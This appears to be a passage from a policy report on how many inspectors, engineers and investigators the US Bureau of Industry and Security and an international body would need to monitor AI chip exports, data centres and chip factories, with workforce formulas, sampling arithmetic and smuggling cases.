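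| Outside expert at BIS under the House bill | About $390,000 | Cost |

The comparison between weapons inspectors' and AI engineers' pay comes from *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari wrote after a two-day research event in April 2026. They say only that senior engineers "may earn" this much, so the range is a rough guide. The inspectors' salaries are also worth more than equal taxable salaries, because staff of international organisations generally pay no national income tax on them. Even so, the lowest AI salary in the range is almost four times the highest inspector's salary. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that weapons inspectorates have recruited from fields with few private employers, so they have never faced competition like this for staff.

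The ordinary US pay scale is higher, but its top rate is still only about 40 percent of $500,000. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, an advocacy paper, describes the federal maximum of about $250,000 as a fraction of what companies offer even average AI specialists.

Competition from AI companies' salaries affects only some inspection jobs. These companies aren't bidding for customs analysts or Malay speakers, and an inspectorate doesn't need the people who design leading models. It does need engineers who can tell whether records are genuine. Many of them would cost less than $500,000, though probably more than $195,200.

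The government could afford to pay a small number of experts well. For example, 25 experts at $1 million each would cost $25 million, less than 6 percent of what BIS has requested for 2027. The main obstacle for a team of that size is that federal law doesn't allow such salaries.

### Why people leave

Four former Commerce Department officials told CBS News anonymously that up to 50 skilled employees had left over the past 18 months, including the "key expert on chips" (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*). The department did not respond to CBS News. Fifty people is about 8 percent of the roughly 629 positions at BIS. Many employers lose that share of their staff in 18 months, but the officials said those who left were among the most experienced, and 50 is twice the number of outside experts that the bill in Congress would allow.

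The officials who have left include Matthew Borman, who had spent over 30 years at the department, and Eileen Albanese, who ran the office in charge of national security controls. Both left in early 2025 and now work at the law firm Akin Gump. Kevin Kurland left after 28 years at BIS, and Dan Clutch, once the acting head of its investigators, went to the machinery maker Caterpillar, according to Business Standard's *Trump admin pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles*. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat* describes two more departures in January 2026, but those officials worked on imported technology such as connected cars.

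Pay hardly comes up in these accounts. The former officials complained to CBS News that Kessler insisted on making even minor decisions himself. A later CBS News report, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, cited sources who said that "dispirited" investigators had begun passing chip cases to the FBI because their leadership was stalling them. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the allegations that Lutnick interfered "completely false". If the sources are right, higher salaries would have kept few of these people.

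BIS has also assigned investigators to other work. RedState, citing The Atlantic, reports that three or four agents at a time, out of fewer than 200 in the bureau, served as bodyguards for Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Agents average 26 cases each, so this would leave about 80 to 100 cases without their usual investigator. The Commerce Department acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited threats against him.

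BIS could make up its losses more easily if it knew which skills it had and which it lacked. GAO found that the bureau has no long-term workforce plan and last did bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016, six years before the first of the current chip controls. Since then it has worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time.

### Clearances and conflicts of interest

Security clearances further shrink the pool of candidates because normally only US citizens can hold one, which excludes many chip and AI engineers who came to the United States to study or work. New employees may also start before their clearance arrives and be unable to do much of the job, like the BIS specialists who couldn't query certain export databases. The BIS STRENGTH Act would relax hiring and pay rules but leave background investigations and ethics rules unchanged.

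The ethics rules matter because the best-qualified candidates tend to come from the companies under inspection. A former Nvidia engineer knows how the firmware works, but may also own Nvidia shares, have friends at the company, or hope to go back. New technical staff at CAISSI must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days and every year after that, which should reveal the shares but can't reveal a hope of future employment.

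Governments could avoid these conflicts of interest by excluding anyone who has worked at a leading AI company. Collin Burns was removed as CAISI director in April after the White House realised that he had previously worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Strictness may be justified for a director, who has a say in every case. For ordinary technical staff, however, such a ban would exclude most of the people who know how these companies run their computing. It would do less damage to keep former employees off cases that involve their old company, or to send inspectors in pairs with different work histories.

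The same problem arises when officials leave. According to Akin Gump's website, Albanese played a "key role" in developing the US controls on AI chips. Exporters presumably get better compliance advice as a result, which also helps BIS. But an official who expects to work for exporters one day may go easy on them now. A waiting period before such moves would reduce this risk but also put off engineers who want to spend only a few years in government.

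### Special pay, short terms and borrowed experts

The BIS STRENGTH Act would let each outside expert stay for up to five years, on a salary up to the maximum for senior-level federal posts. Total compensation could not exceed the Vice President's. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the House version, *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026), projects that BIS would fill all 25 places by the end of fiscal 2027 if the bill passes, at a cost of $45 million through 2031.

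CBO's figure of $390,000 per expert includes benefits and operating expenses. IFP assumes that total cost is about 1.8 times salary, which would put the salary at around $217,000. That is only 11 percent above the top of the ordinary pay scale, so the bill may help BIS more by speeding up hiring than by raising pay. If BIS divided the 25 experts evenly among the four scarce skills in the table, it would have only about six people per skill to cover everything the bureau controls. The hiring authority would expire after five years.

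Short appointments are a way to recruit people who don't want a government career. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted to attract them for "tours of duty" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). CAISI can extend the appointment it advertised for up to four years, and has also invited guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits. IFP mentions borrowing staff from other agencies and, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, from universities and some other institutions, but it regards these loans as stopgaps.

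A four-year term is probably long enough for a machine learning engineer, whose knowledge goes out of date quickly anyway. It works less well for licensing and smuggling cases, because an expert who starts on an investigation might leave before the trial. This work needs permanent staff who remember which front companies have appeared in earlier cases.

Borrowing also takes time to organise. In February 2025 CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, announced a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions, came out in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied much of the expertise in building tests. Scale's head of policy said the company could repeat this in other fields, but the government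 had to analyse the results and make the decisions. An agency therefore needs some experts of its own even when a contractor does most of the work. A later section covers the further problems raised by handing whole inspections to private auditors.

The national laboratories may be a better source for some of the scarce skills. The US Department of Energy's laboratories operate some of the world's largest supercomputers, and many of their staff already have clearances. They don't sell AI chips or rent out computing, so their engineers have fewer conflicts of interest than engineers in industry. IFP expects CAISSI to develop its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks together with agencies such as the Energy Department. BIS could similarly pay the laboratories for a firmware specialist by the day, for a few inspections a year. But the laboratories have their own work, and would be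 reluctant to release their best people in an emergency.

### Who pays

Budgets for AI expertise vary widely depending on what they are meant to achieve. IFP thinks CAISI could do the basics of its job for $26 million a year and the full job for $84 million. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the center permanently in law provides $20 million, although he thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what the center would need.

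New regulators could increase the competition for staff. Three broader US proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. If one of these proposals becomes law, the new regulator will seek the same machine learning and security engineers as BIS and CAISSI, and will have the same trouble finding them unless the law lets it pay more.

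The government could also charge the industry, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does to recover most of its budget. A fee of $100 on each of a million exported chips would raise $100 million and add about 0.3 percent to the price of a chip that sells for about $30,000. This revenue would be steadier than fines, which depend on catching violators. But an agency funded by chip sales may become reluctant to restrict them, so it would be safer for Congress to set the fee in law and decide the number of inspectors separately. IFP also supports a foundation that could take money from industry and philanthropies for CAISSI's fellowships and partnerships. Donations carry a similar risk, and a company can stop giving when it dislikes a result.

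### Do agents pay for themselves?

The best support for Lutnick's claim that agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines comes from David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS. In fiscal 2025 his division had $87 million in funding and generated $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, according to IANS's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). The total is 3.2 times the funding, or 2.2 times if only the penalties count. Kessler's higher total for 2025 probably covers a different period or different kinds of payment.

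So the lower end of Lutnick's range matches the return from one good year. The division would have needed about $870 million to reach the upper end. Including the poor results of 2024 lowers the return to about 1.7 times the cost, or slightly more if the 2024 figure leaves out forfeitures.

The average is also a poor guide to what additional agents would bring in. To bring in three times their $151.9 million cost, the agents and support staff in the 2027 request would have to add about $456 million a year, far more than the whole division produced in 2025. They might manage this, since BIS has more leads than it can follow. But cases take four to five years, so most of the money from agents hired in 2027 would not arrive before 2031.

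Peters also wants Congress to raise the maximum penalties. For most violations, the limit is now about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, compared with up to $1.2 million per violation for military exports. There may be good reasons to raise it, but doing so would also improve the ratio of fines to costs even if agents investigated no more than they do now.

The 2025 figures are a respectable argument for hiring investigators, but it would be a mistake to tie the number of staff to fines. Agents would have a reason to pursue large American companies, which keep records and can pay, over a Hong Kong reseller with no assets or office, even though the reseller may well be the one sending AI chips to China. Officers who visit a data centre and find every server in place bring in no fines, and neither do licensing engineers who stop a bad sale beforehand. If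 the controls worked well enough that companies stopped breaking them, fines would fall and BIS would have to lay off the people who had made them work.

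## How can the number of inspectors needed be worked out?

The US government has no official figure for how many people BIS needs. According to GAO, an agency that wants one has to list what its staff do, how often they do it and how long it takes. BIS last did this for the whole bureau in 2016. The result was supposed to guide its growth from fiscal 2018 to 2022, but the budget requests for those years never mentioned it. BIS officials couldn't confirm whether anyone had used it after 2017, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

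Since then BIS has mostly counted its output, such as end-use checks, which rose by 46 percent between 2013 and 2023. If each check also took twice as long (an invented figure), the work would have almost tripled, but the count would still show a 46 percent rise. In March 2024 the Commerce Department wrote a new workload document that gave specific numbers of extra enforcement and technical experts. BIS told GAO that a staffing model had produced the numbers, but the material it provided didn't include the model. GAO left the numbers out of its report because BIS called them highly preliminary.

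BIS officials said unpredictable budgets discourage them from forecasting more than a year ahead. They also said legal limits on spending often lead them to cut their budget requests substantially, so the requests are a poor guide to how many people BIS thinks it needs. The Commerce Department has accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term workforce plan.

### The argument over a target

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General asked BIS to work out how many checks would be enough. BIS refused, saying the number depends on the administration's changing priorities and on whether officers can get access to the sites. It also said staff would rush their checks to meet an "arbitrary" number.

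This worry is reasonable, because an officer who has to complete 150 checks a year will be tempted to visit small, cooperative companies near the embassy. A large data centre takes days and still counts as one check. But BIS already runs this risk because, as the inspector general replied, it sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan. It has no analysis of whether those targets are high enough, so it also can't say how many more export control officers it needs.

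BIS could do the analysis without making the result a quota for individual officers. It could also state its goal as a probability, such as a 95 percent chance of noticing within a year that 1,000 chips have gone missing, because an officer can't get closer to that goal by choosing easy visits.

### What outsiders have estimated

There seems to be no published headcount for an international AI inspectorate. Harack and colleagues call scale the key remaining problem with human inspectors, because the world already has millions of AI chips, too many to inspect fully at short intervals. They recommend using inspectors to confirm that all the hardware in a data centre complies, to recheck small parts of it after repairs or when another state asks, and to make random visits. They consider this feasible with "a reasonable number of inspectors", but don't give a figure. For calculations, they refer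 to a 2023 paper by Shavit, whose scheme depends on chip features that don't exist yet.

Other proposals are similarly vague about staff. Three of the six verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe rely mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with employees, and national intelligence work. In their summary, they write that these methods need relatively little preparation, but don't give the number of interviewers or analysts required. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a central division would coordinate inspections, and member states would carry them out with their own staff, including those in intelligence agencies. Member states would employ much of the workforce and keep some of it secret, so even an accurate headcount for the central division would be little help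 in estimating the total.

The estimates for export controls are more specific, but each covers only part of the work. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* estimated that BIS's enforcement arm needed 48 more positions and $18.4 million a year. CSIS reasoned that better software would help analysts find more suspicious companies, which somebody would then have to visit or investigate. The analysts were already finding more than enough of these companies to keep the existing staff busy.

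Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers of AI chips pay private auditors to inspect them. It estimates, "with high uncertainty", that BIS would need three people for two to five months to set this up, and then 6 to 14 people to run it. Those people would supervise the auditors, who aren't included in the estimate. For every million chips, the auditors would make about 70 inspections a month, at a cost of $2.5 million a year, to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of any given chip within six months.

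That comes to 840 inspections a year at about $3,000 each. The new agents and support staff in BIS's 2027 request would each cost about $485,000 a year, or $2,200 per working day, so $3,000 would buy less than a day and a half of their time. Private auditors may well be cheaper, and Grunewald expects competition to reduce the cost further. Still, $3,000 seems low for inspecting a large data centre, including travel and a report.

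### From visits to inspectors

The number of field inspectors follows from four inputs:

**field inspectors = sites × visits per site per year × person-days per visit ÷ field days per inspector per year**

Suppose an agency has to inspect 500 data centres four times a year, and each visit takes four inspectors three days, or 12 person-days. That makes 24,000 person-days a year. If each inspector can spend 100 days a year on site, the agency needs 240 field inspectors. (All of these inputs are invented.)

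A figure of 100 field days leaves about 120 of the year's roughly 220 working days for travel, preparation, reports and training. It's easy to count this time twice, for example by including report writing in the 12 person-days and also subtracting it from the inspector's year.

The agency also needs staff who don't visit sites, since the delays in BIS's end-use checks mostly arose in desk work. If it has one desk analyst for every two field inspectors, 20 laboratory specialists to examine suspicious chips and firmware, and one supervisor for every eight of these people, the total is 240 + 120 + 20 + 48 = 428. These ratios are assumptions too, but an agency that budgeted only for the 240 inspectors would probably soon have a backlog.

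Doubling the sites, the visits or the person-days doubles the number of inspectors needed, and so does halving the field days. But some of these inputs are much more uncertain than others. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest as in the example. The ranges are rough guesses.

| Input | Range | Field inspectors needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sites | 300 to 1,000 | 144 to 480 |
| Visits per site per year | 1 to 12 | 60 to 720 |
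| Person-days per visit | 3 to 30 | 60 to 600 |
| Field days per inspector per year | 150 to 80 | 160 to 300 |

On these ranges, the number of visits affects the headcount most, closely followed by the length of each visit. Both are largely policy choices, whereas the number of sites depends mostly on the industry and the rule's size limit. The agency needs six inspectors if all four inputs are at the favourable ends of their ranges, and 4,500 if all are at the unfavourable ends. A headcount for an AI inspectorate therefore means very little unless the inputs are stated too.

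The formula works for visits but not for a permanent presence. Scher and Thiergart suggest joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, which they consider highly feasible within two years. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time people. One post at each of the 500 sites would therefore require about 2,500 people, ten times the number of field inspectors in the example. Cameras watched from a central office would require far fewer people, but someone would still have to install them and check them for tampering.

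### How many chips to check

The length of a visit depends partly on how many chips the inspectors examine. They rarely need to look at all of them. The number they do need is approximately

**n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))**

where N is the number of chips the operator has declared, d is the number that are missing, and β is the chance of missing the fraud that the agency is willing to accept.

If inspectors check a random fraction n/N of the chips, the probability that any one missing chip is left out of the sample is 1 − n/N. The probability that all d missing chips are left out is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

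The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses a formula of the same form to decide how many items to examine. The formula is approximate, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that it overstates the exact number by at most three items in any case relevant to the agency's work.

Here is what the formula gives if the agency wants a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip, so that β is 5 percent:

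| Chips declared | Chips missing | Share missing | Chips to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 percent | about 300 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 percent | about 2,950 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.01 percent | about 25,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 percent | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 percent | about 3,000 |

The sample size depends far more on the share that is missing than on the size of the site. Requiring more certainty also has a fairly small effect by comparison. Raising the 95 percent to 99 percent in the top row increases the sample from 300 to about 460.

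The agency therefore has to decide how small a theft it wants to catch. The IAEA bases its threshold on a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, and an AI inspectorate could base its own on the number of chips needed for a forbidden training run. This choice greatly affects staffing. At ten minutes per chip, 300 checks take about six person-days, which leaves six of the 12 in the example for paperwork and interviews. Checking 2,950 chips takes about 61 person-days. With the same six for paperwork and interviews, the agency would need 1,340 field inspectors instead of 240.

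Drawing one sample from all the chips in a country would require far fewer checks than drawing a separate sample at each site. Checking 300 chips at each of 500 sites takes 150,000 checks per round. If those sites hold 5 million chips in total, about 15,000 random checks across all of them would be enough to detect 1,000 missing chips. But a national sample might include only a few chips from any particular data centre, so it wouldn't show that the data centre is complying.

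*How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) proposed a single sample of this kind for exported chips. Sellers would register each chip's owner with BIS, and inspectors would ask randomly chosen owners to show that they still had the chip. It estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling chips by the thousand. The formula gives about the same number if 1,000 chips are missing from a stock of 2.2 million, and about 23,000 if the stock is 10 million.

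Schneider and his co-authors put the cost at under $5 million a year, or less than $1,000 per inspection. That could be realistic if one trip covers many chips and, as they suggest, inspectors use the chip companies' existing maintenance networks, but it wouldn't pay for 5,000 separate trips abroad.

Random checks should easily detect smuggling on the scale that some researchers suspect. Grunewald cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. If the register listed 5 million chips abroad (an invented figure) and 100,000 of them were no longer at their registered locations, about 150 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the missing chips. BIS would then know that it had a problem, though finding the chip's last registered owner would be only the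 first step in an investigation.

### When the formula fails

These small samples are enough only if the inspectors choose at random and the list they choose from is complete. A dishonest operator will try to defeat both assumptions. The calculation no longer holds if the operator can steer inspectors away from certain racks or learns the selection a day in advance, and it doesn't cover chips that were never on the list.

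The other assumption is that inspectors can recognise a missing chip when they select it. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried convincing serial-number stickers. If a fake fools the inspector half the time, the sample has to be about twice as large, and if it always fools the inspector, even checking every chip won't help. An agency may therefore gain more by spending an extra hour confirming that a server runs than by reading another six labels.

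Chips also tend to go missing in groups. Suppose the 100,000 chips are in servers of eight, and a thief takes whole servers. An inspector who opens one server and reads all eight serial numbers learns little more than by reading one. The inspector should therefore sample about 300 servers, rather than 300 chips from 38 servers.

Honest mistakes create more work, which the sampling formula leaves out. A chip may be away for repair, or a technician may have moved it to a different rack without updating the inventory. If this is true of 0.2 percent of the chips at an honest site, a sample of 300 has a 45 percent chance of including at least one. Somebody has to follow up each mismatch before the agency can accuse anyone.

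### Why more visits may achieve little

In both formulas, the agency chooses the number of visits. The formulas don't account for whether more visits improve compliance, which researchers tested on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by a network of development economists, describes the design of the experiment. From 2009 to 2011 the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 960 heavily polluting plants. They randomly assigned 481 plants to receive more inspections and left 479 under the usual system, so the regulator's staff couldn't choose which plants got the extra visits. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each of the next three quarters, so it could expect about three visits a year. An environmental engineer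 and a scientist made each visit. The first group received more than twice as many inspections as the second.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reported that the extra visits raised compliance only slightly, probably because they went to the wrong plants. They found fewer extreme violators than visits to plants the regulator had chosen itself. When it was free to choose, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year, while the ones it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. The paper estimated that inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the result on compliance.

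The comparison between chip smuggling and pollution is inexact. A factory owner may find it cheaper to pay an occasional penalty than to buy cleaner equipment, however often inspectors come. A reseller who has shipped servers to China can't bring them back before the next visit, so one good inspection may be enough to expose the sale. But the point about targeting probably still applies. Most data centre operators have no intention of smuggling, so inspectors will rarely find more on a fourth visit than on the third. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend reserving on-site inspections for high-risk exports, because these inspections take so much labour.

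The Gujarat regulator had some idea of which plants were dirty, although Duflo and her co-authors call its information poor. BIS may be worse off, since its specialists kept no record of how they chose their targets. An agency that relies entirely on its own suspicions can't tell how much it is missing elsewhere. It can guard against this by choosing most sites by risk and some at random, and by always choosing the chips within a site at random.

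In the example with 500 data centres, the agency might visit the 50 riskiest every month and pick 100 of the other 450 at random for one visit a year. This would take 700 visits a year instead of 2,000, and 84 field inspectors instead of 240. If inspectors found nothing wrong at the 100 randomly chosen sites, the agency could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 12 of the 450 had a problem, provided that a visit reliably reveals one. However, 350 data centres would not be inspected at all that year.

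## How many people would it take to monitor chip production and shipments?

Counting new AI chips involves fewer sites than any other inspection job. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto wafers. TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, the processors that do an AI chip's arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. TSMC also does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins the processor and memory, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints.

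*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. But the old chips matter less each year, because the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. If that continued, chips made in the first nine months of monitoring would have about as much computing power as all the chips made before.

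### The factories to cover

Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Some newer chips, such as Google's TPUv7, use the three-nanometre process, according to Epoch AI. TrendForce (2026) reports that TSMC began two-nanometre production in late 2025 at plants in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. Those plants may well make future AI chips.

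TSMC's main packaging plants for AI chips are in Taiwan too. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) lists plants in Tainan, Zhunan and Chiayi, and another in Taichung was due for completion this year. Qin and Yang report in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* that the first Chiayi plant is already in mass production.

China's plants are harder to count because there seems to be no reliable public list of them. The country's output is small so far. Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, compared with Nvidia's 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. A treaty inspectorate would still have to cover the Chinese plants, since other countries would be unlikely to accept limits on their own chips otherwise.

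In the table, the places and companies are real, but the ranges are assumptions for the staffing estimate below.

| Stage | Companies and places | Sites assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography machines | ASML | 1 |
| Logic chips | TSMC, mainly in Taiwan, with a plant in Phoenix | 4 to 8 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 5 to 10 |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC at four places in Taiwan, Amkor and SPIL in Arizona | 6 to 20 |
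| All stages in China | Huawei's suppliers and others | 4 to 16 |
| Total | | 20 to 55 |

The number of people needed depends on what counts as a site. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* counts nine TSMC sites with dozens of factories, most of which don't make AI chips. The number is also likely to grow. TSMC is building 25 chip and packaging plants in 2026, 13 of them in Taiwan, compared with the five or six a year it used to add, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026).

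### Engineers, accountants and guards

The draft treaty would have inspectors follow each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until it is installed in a declared data centre. A plant where inspectors couldn't do this would have to stop making AI chips, which would give its owner a strong reason to cooperate. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors and cameras could be in the factories within a year.

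| Task | Who does it | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconcile wafers started, yields and finished chips | Process engineer and accountant | Monthly or quarterly visits |
| Record serial numbers | The plant's machines, with a technician to check them | Continuous recording, periodic checks |
| Watch packaging and test sites | Guard with cameras | Continuous |
| Follow chips to server makers | Accountant | Two to four visits a year |
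| Audit distributors and resellers | Accountant, then an investigator if something looks wrong | One or two visits a year, some unannounced |

The process engineer has to work out which wafers hold AI chips. The four largest American designers of AI chips used about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and much of the rest went into products such as phones. The same four companies used about 87 percent of its advanced packaging capacity. AI chips are therefore easier to count at the packaging stage, where they make up almost everything on the line.

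It's also the best place for guards. The American monitors at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk could focus on vehicles big enough to hold a missile, but a dishonest employee could carry AI chips out in a bag. Guards would have to check people and parcels as well as trucks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes security processors for AI chips, recommends shipping parts between plants in packaging that reveals tampering.

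Recording serial numbers takes few people if the plant's machines do it as they test each chip. *ICtoken* (2024) describes a digital register in which the owner enrols each chip after fabrication, and everyone who later handles the chip, through to the recycler, logs the transfer. The scheme is partly meant to counter "overbuilding", in which a factory makes more chips than the designer ordered. The extra chips wouldn't work, but the design would need special circuits to ensure this.

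The accountant has to keep track of stock, because chips can sit in a warehouse for months. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Reuters reported that it had around 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025. Subtracting the year's sales from the year's production would have made hundreds of thousands of chips appear to be missing. Epoch AI assumes that, even without such a stockpile, about ten weeks pass between finishing a wafer and selling the chip.

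### How scrap can hide missing chips

A die is a single processor cut from a wafer, and yield is the share of dies that work. Epoch AI puts yields for advanced processes at 50 to 85 percent, with lower yields for larger dies. The more precisely inspectors can estimate a factory's true yield, the fewer working dies it could pass off as scrap.

Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, or 600,000 dies in all. (The example is invented, and so are the yield ranges after the first row.)

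| What inspectors know | Possible yield | Good dies | Dies the range could hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the industry's usual range | 50 to 85 percent | 300,000 to 510,000 | 210,000 |
| The plant's record with similar designs | 67 to 73 percent | 402,000 to 438,000 | 36,000 |
| Test results for every wafer, with spot checks | 69.5 to 70.5 percent | 417,000 to 423,000 | 6,000 |

Real production is far larger than this. Epoch AI's figures imply that AI chips used about 345,000 of TSMC's wafers in 2025. At 60 dies per wafer, one percentage point of yield is about 207,000 dies. That would be enough for about 100,000 two-die chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell, roughly as many chips as smugglers are thought to have taken to China in 2024.

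Public data isn't precise enough to answer a question this detailed. Epoch AI estimated TSMC's output of three-nanometre wafers from the company's revenue, and its quarterly figures for 2025 were 4 to 13 percent higher than those of SemiAnalysis, another research firm. Inspectors would need the plant's own records.

A process engineer could narrow the gap a good deal by retesting rejects. At a yield of 70 percent, the factory in the example has 180,000 rejects. If the plant hid 1,800 good dies among them, or 1 percent, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But this works only if the rejects are still there, so someone has to seal them, count them and watch their destruction.

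Memory sales provide a separate check. If the factory reports a yield of 65 percent when the true figure is 70, it has 30,000 unreported good dies. Turning them into AI chips with six stacks of memory each would take 180,000 extra stacks. An accountant with the sales records of the three memory makers would have a good chance of noticing an order that size.

This check is weaker after packaging, because the plant throws away the die and its memory together when a package fails. Packaging yields are usually 95 to 99 percent for mature processes, so the number of working chips from a batch of 400,000 could be uncertain by 16,000. If the plant ran the tests itself, it could also record working chips as failures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests sending security processors from each production line to randomly chosen test sites, which would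 also help with AI chips.

The gap is probably wider in China. Its factories can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so their yields are likely to be lower and less familiar to foreign engineers. An inspectorate might have to spend several months measuring yields at a Chinese plant before it could rely on the accounts.

### A range for field staff

The estimate below uses the workload formula with inputs that are all assumptions. It again assumes 100 field days a year per inspector and five people for each round-the-clock guard post. The low case has guards at eight packaging and test plants and the high case has them at 28, assuming that half of the Chinese sites do this work.

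| Work | Low case | People | High case | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits to the factories | 20 sites × 4 visits × 10 days | 8 | 55 sites × 12 visits × 15 days | 99 |
| Guards at packaging and test plants | 8 sites × 1 post | 40 | 28 sites × 2 posts | 280 |
| Visits to server makers | 20 sites × 2 visits × 6 days | 2 | 50 sites × 4 visits × 12 days | 24 |
| Audits of distributors and resellers | 200 firms × 1 visit × 5 days | 10 | 2,000 firms × 2 visits × 10 days | 400 |
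| Total | | about 60 | | about 800 |

Monitoring the factories would take between 48 and 379 people, most of them guards. If half of the people who visit factories are process engineers, the agency would need between 4 and 50 process engineers. Finding that many might be feasible, even though governments have few people with this skill. Cameras could replace some of the guards, but the response would be slower when something goes wrong.

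New plants would add to the high case. If ten of the 25 plants TSMC is building package AI chips, the agency would need about 120 more people. Doubling output at an existing plant would require few extra staff, because the gates would stay the same and machines would record the serial numbers.

These figures fit reasonably well with *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Its rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI hardware would cost about as much as, or less than, the nuclear material inspections that states already accept. That estimate mainly concerns data centres, so it is only a loose check on the figures for factories.

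### Distributors and the Super Micro case

The high case for distributors and resellers is 40 times the low case, mostly because the number of resellers is so uncertain. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow the full paper trail of every chip. They propose tracing a random sample instead, much as certifiers trace sustainable timber or palm oil, and think language models could do much of the reading. But they expect this approach to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, because documents can be forged.

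Devices that report a chip's location don't help much with chips in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running and connected to a network to respond. Customs officers can stop a suspicious shipment, but they open only a small share of the containers that cross a border. Much of the work therefore falls to investigators, often after the goods have gone.

The Super Micro indictment of March 2026 accuses three men of conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which co-led the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

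If an eight-chip server costs $300,000, then $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers containing 67,000 chips. If the allegations are true, a perfect count at the factories would probably not have raised suspicion, because the servers came from an established manufacturer. Inspectors would have had the serial numbers from factory records, but someone would still have had to find out where the servers were.

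A criminal case requires much more than that. Investigators have to establish who controlled each company, what each defendant knew and where the goods went, often from records in several countries. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but the Justice Department normally has to have the reseller arrested and extradited before a trial.

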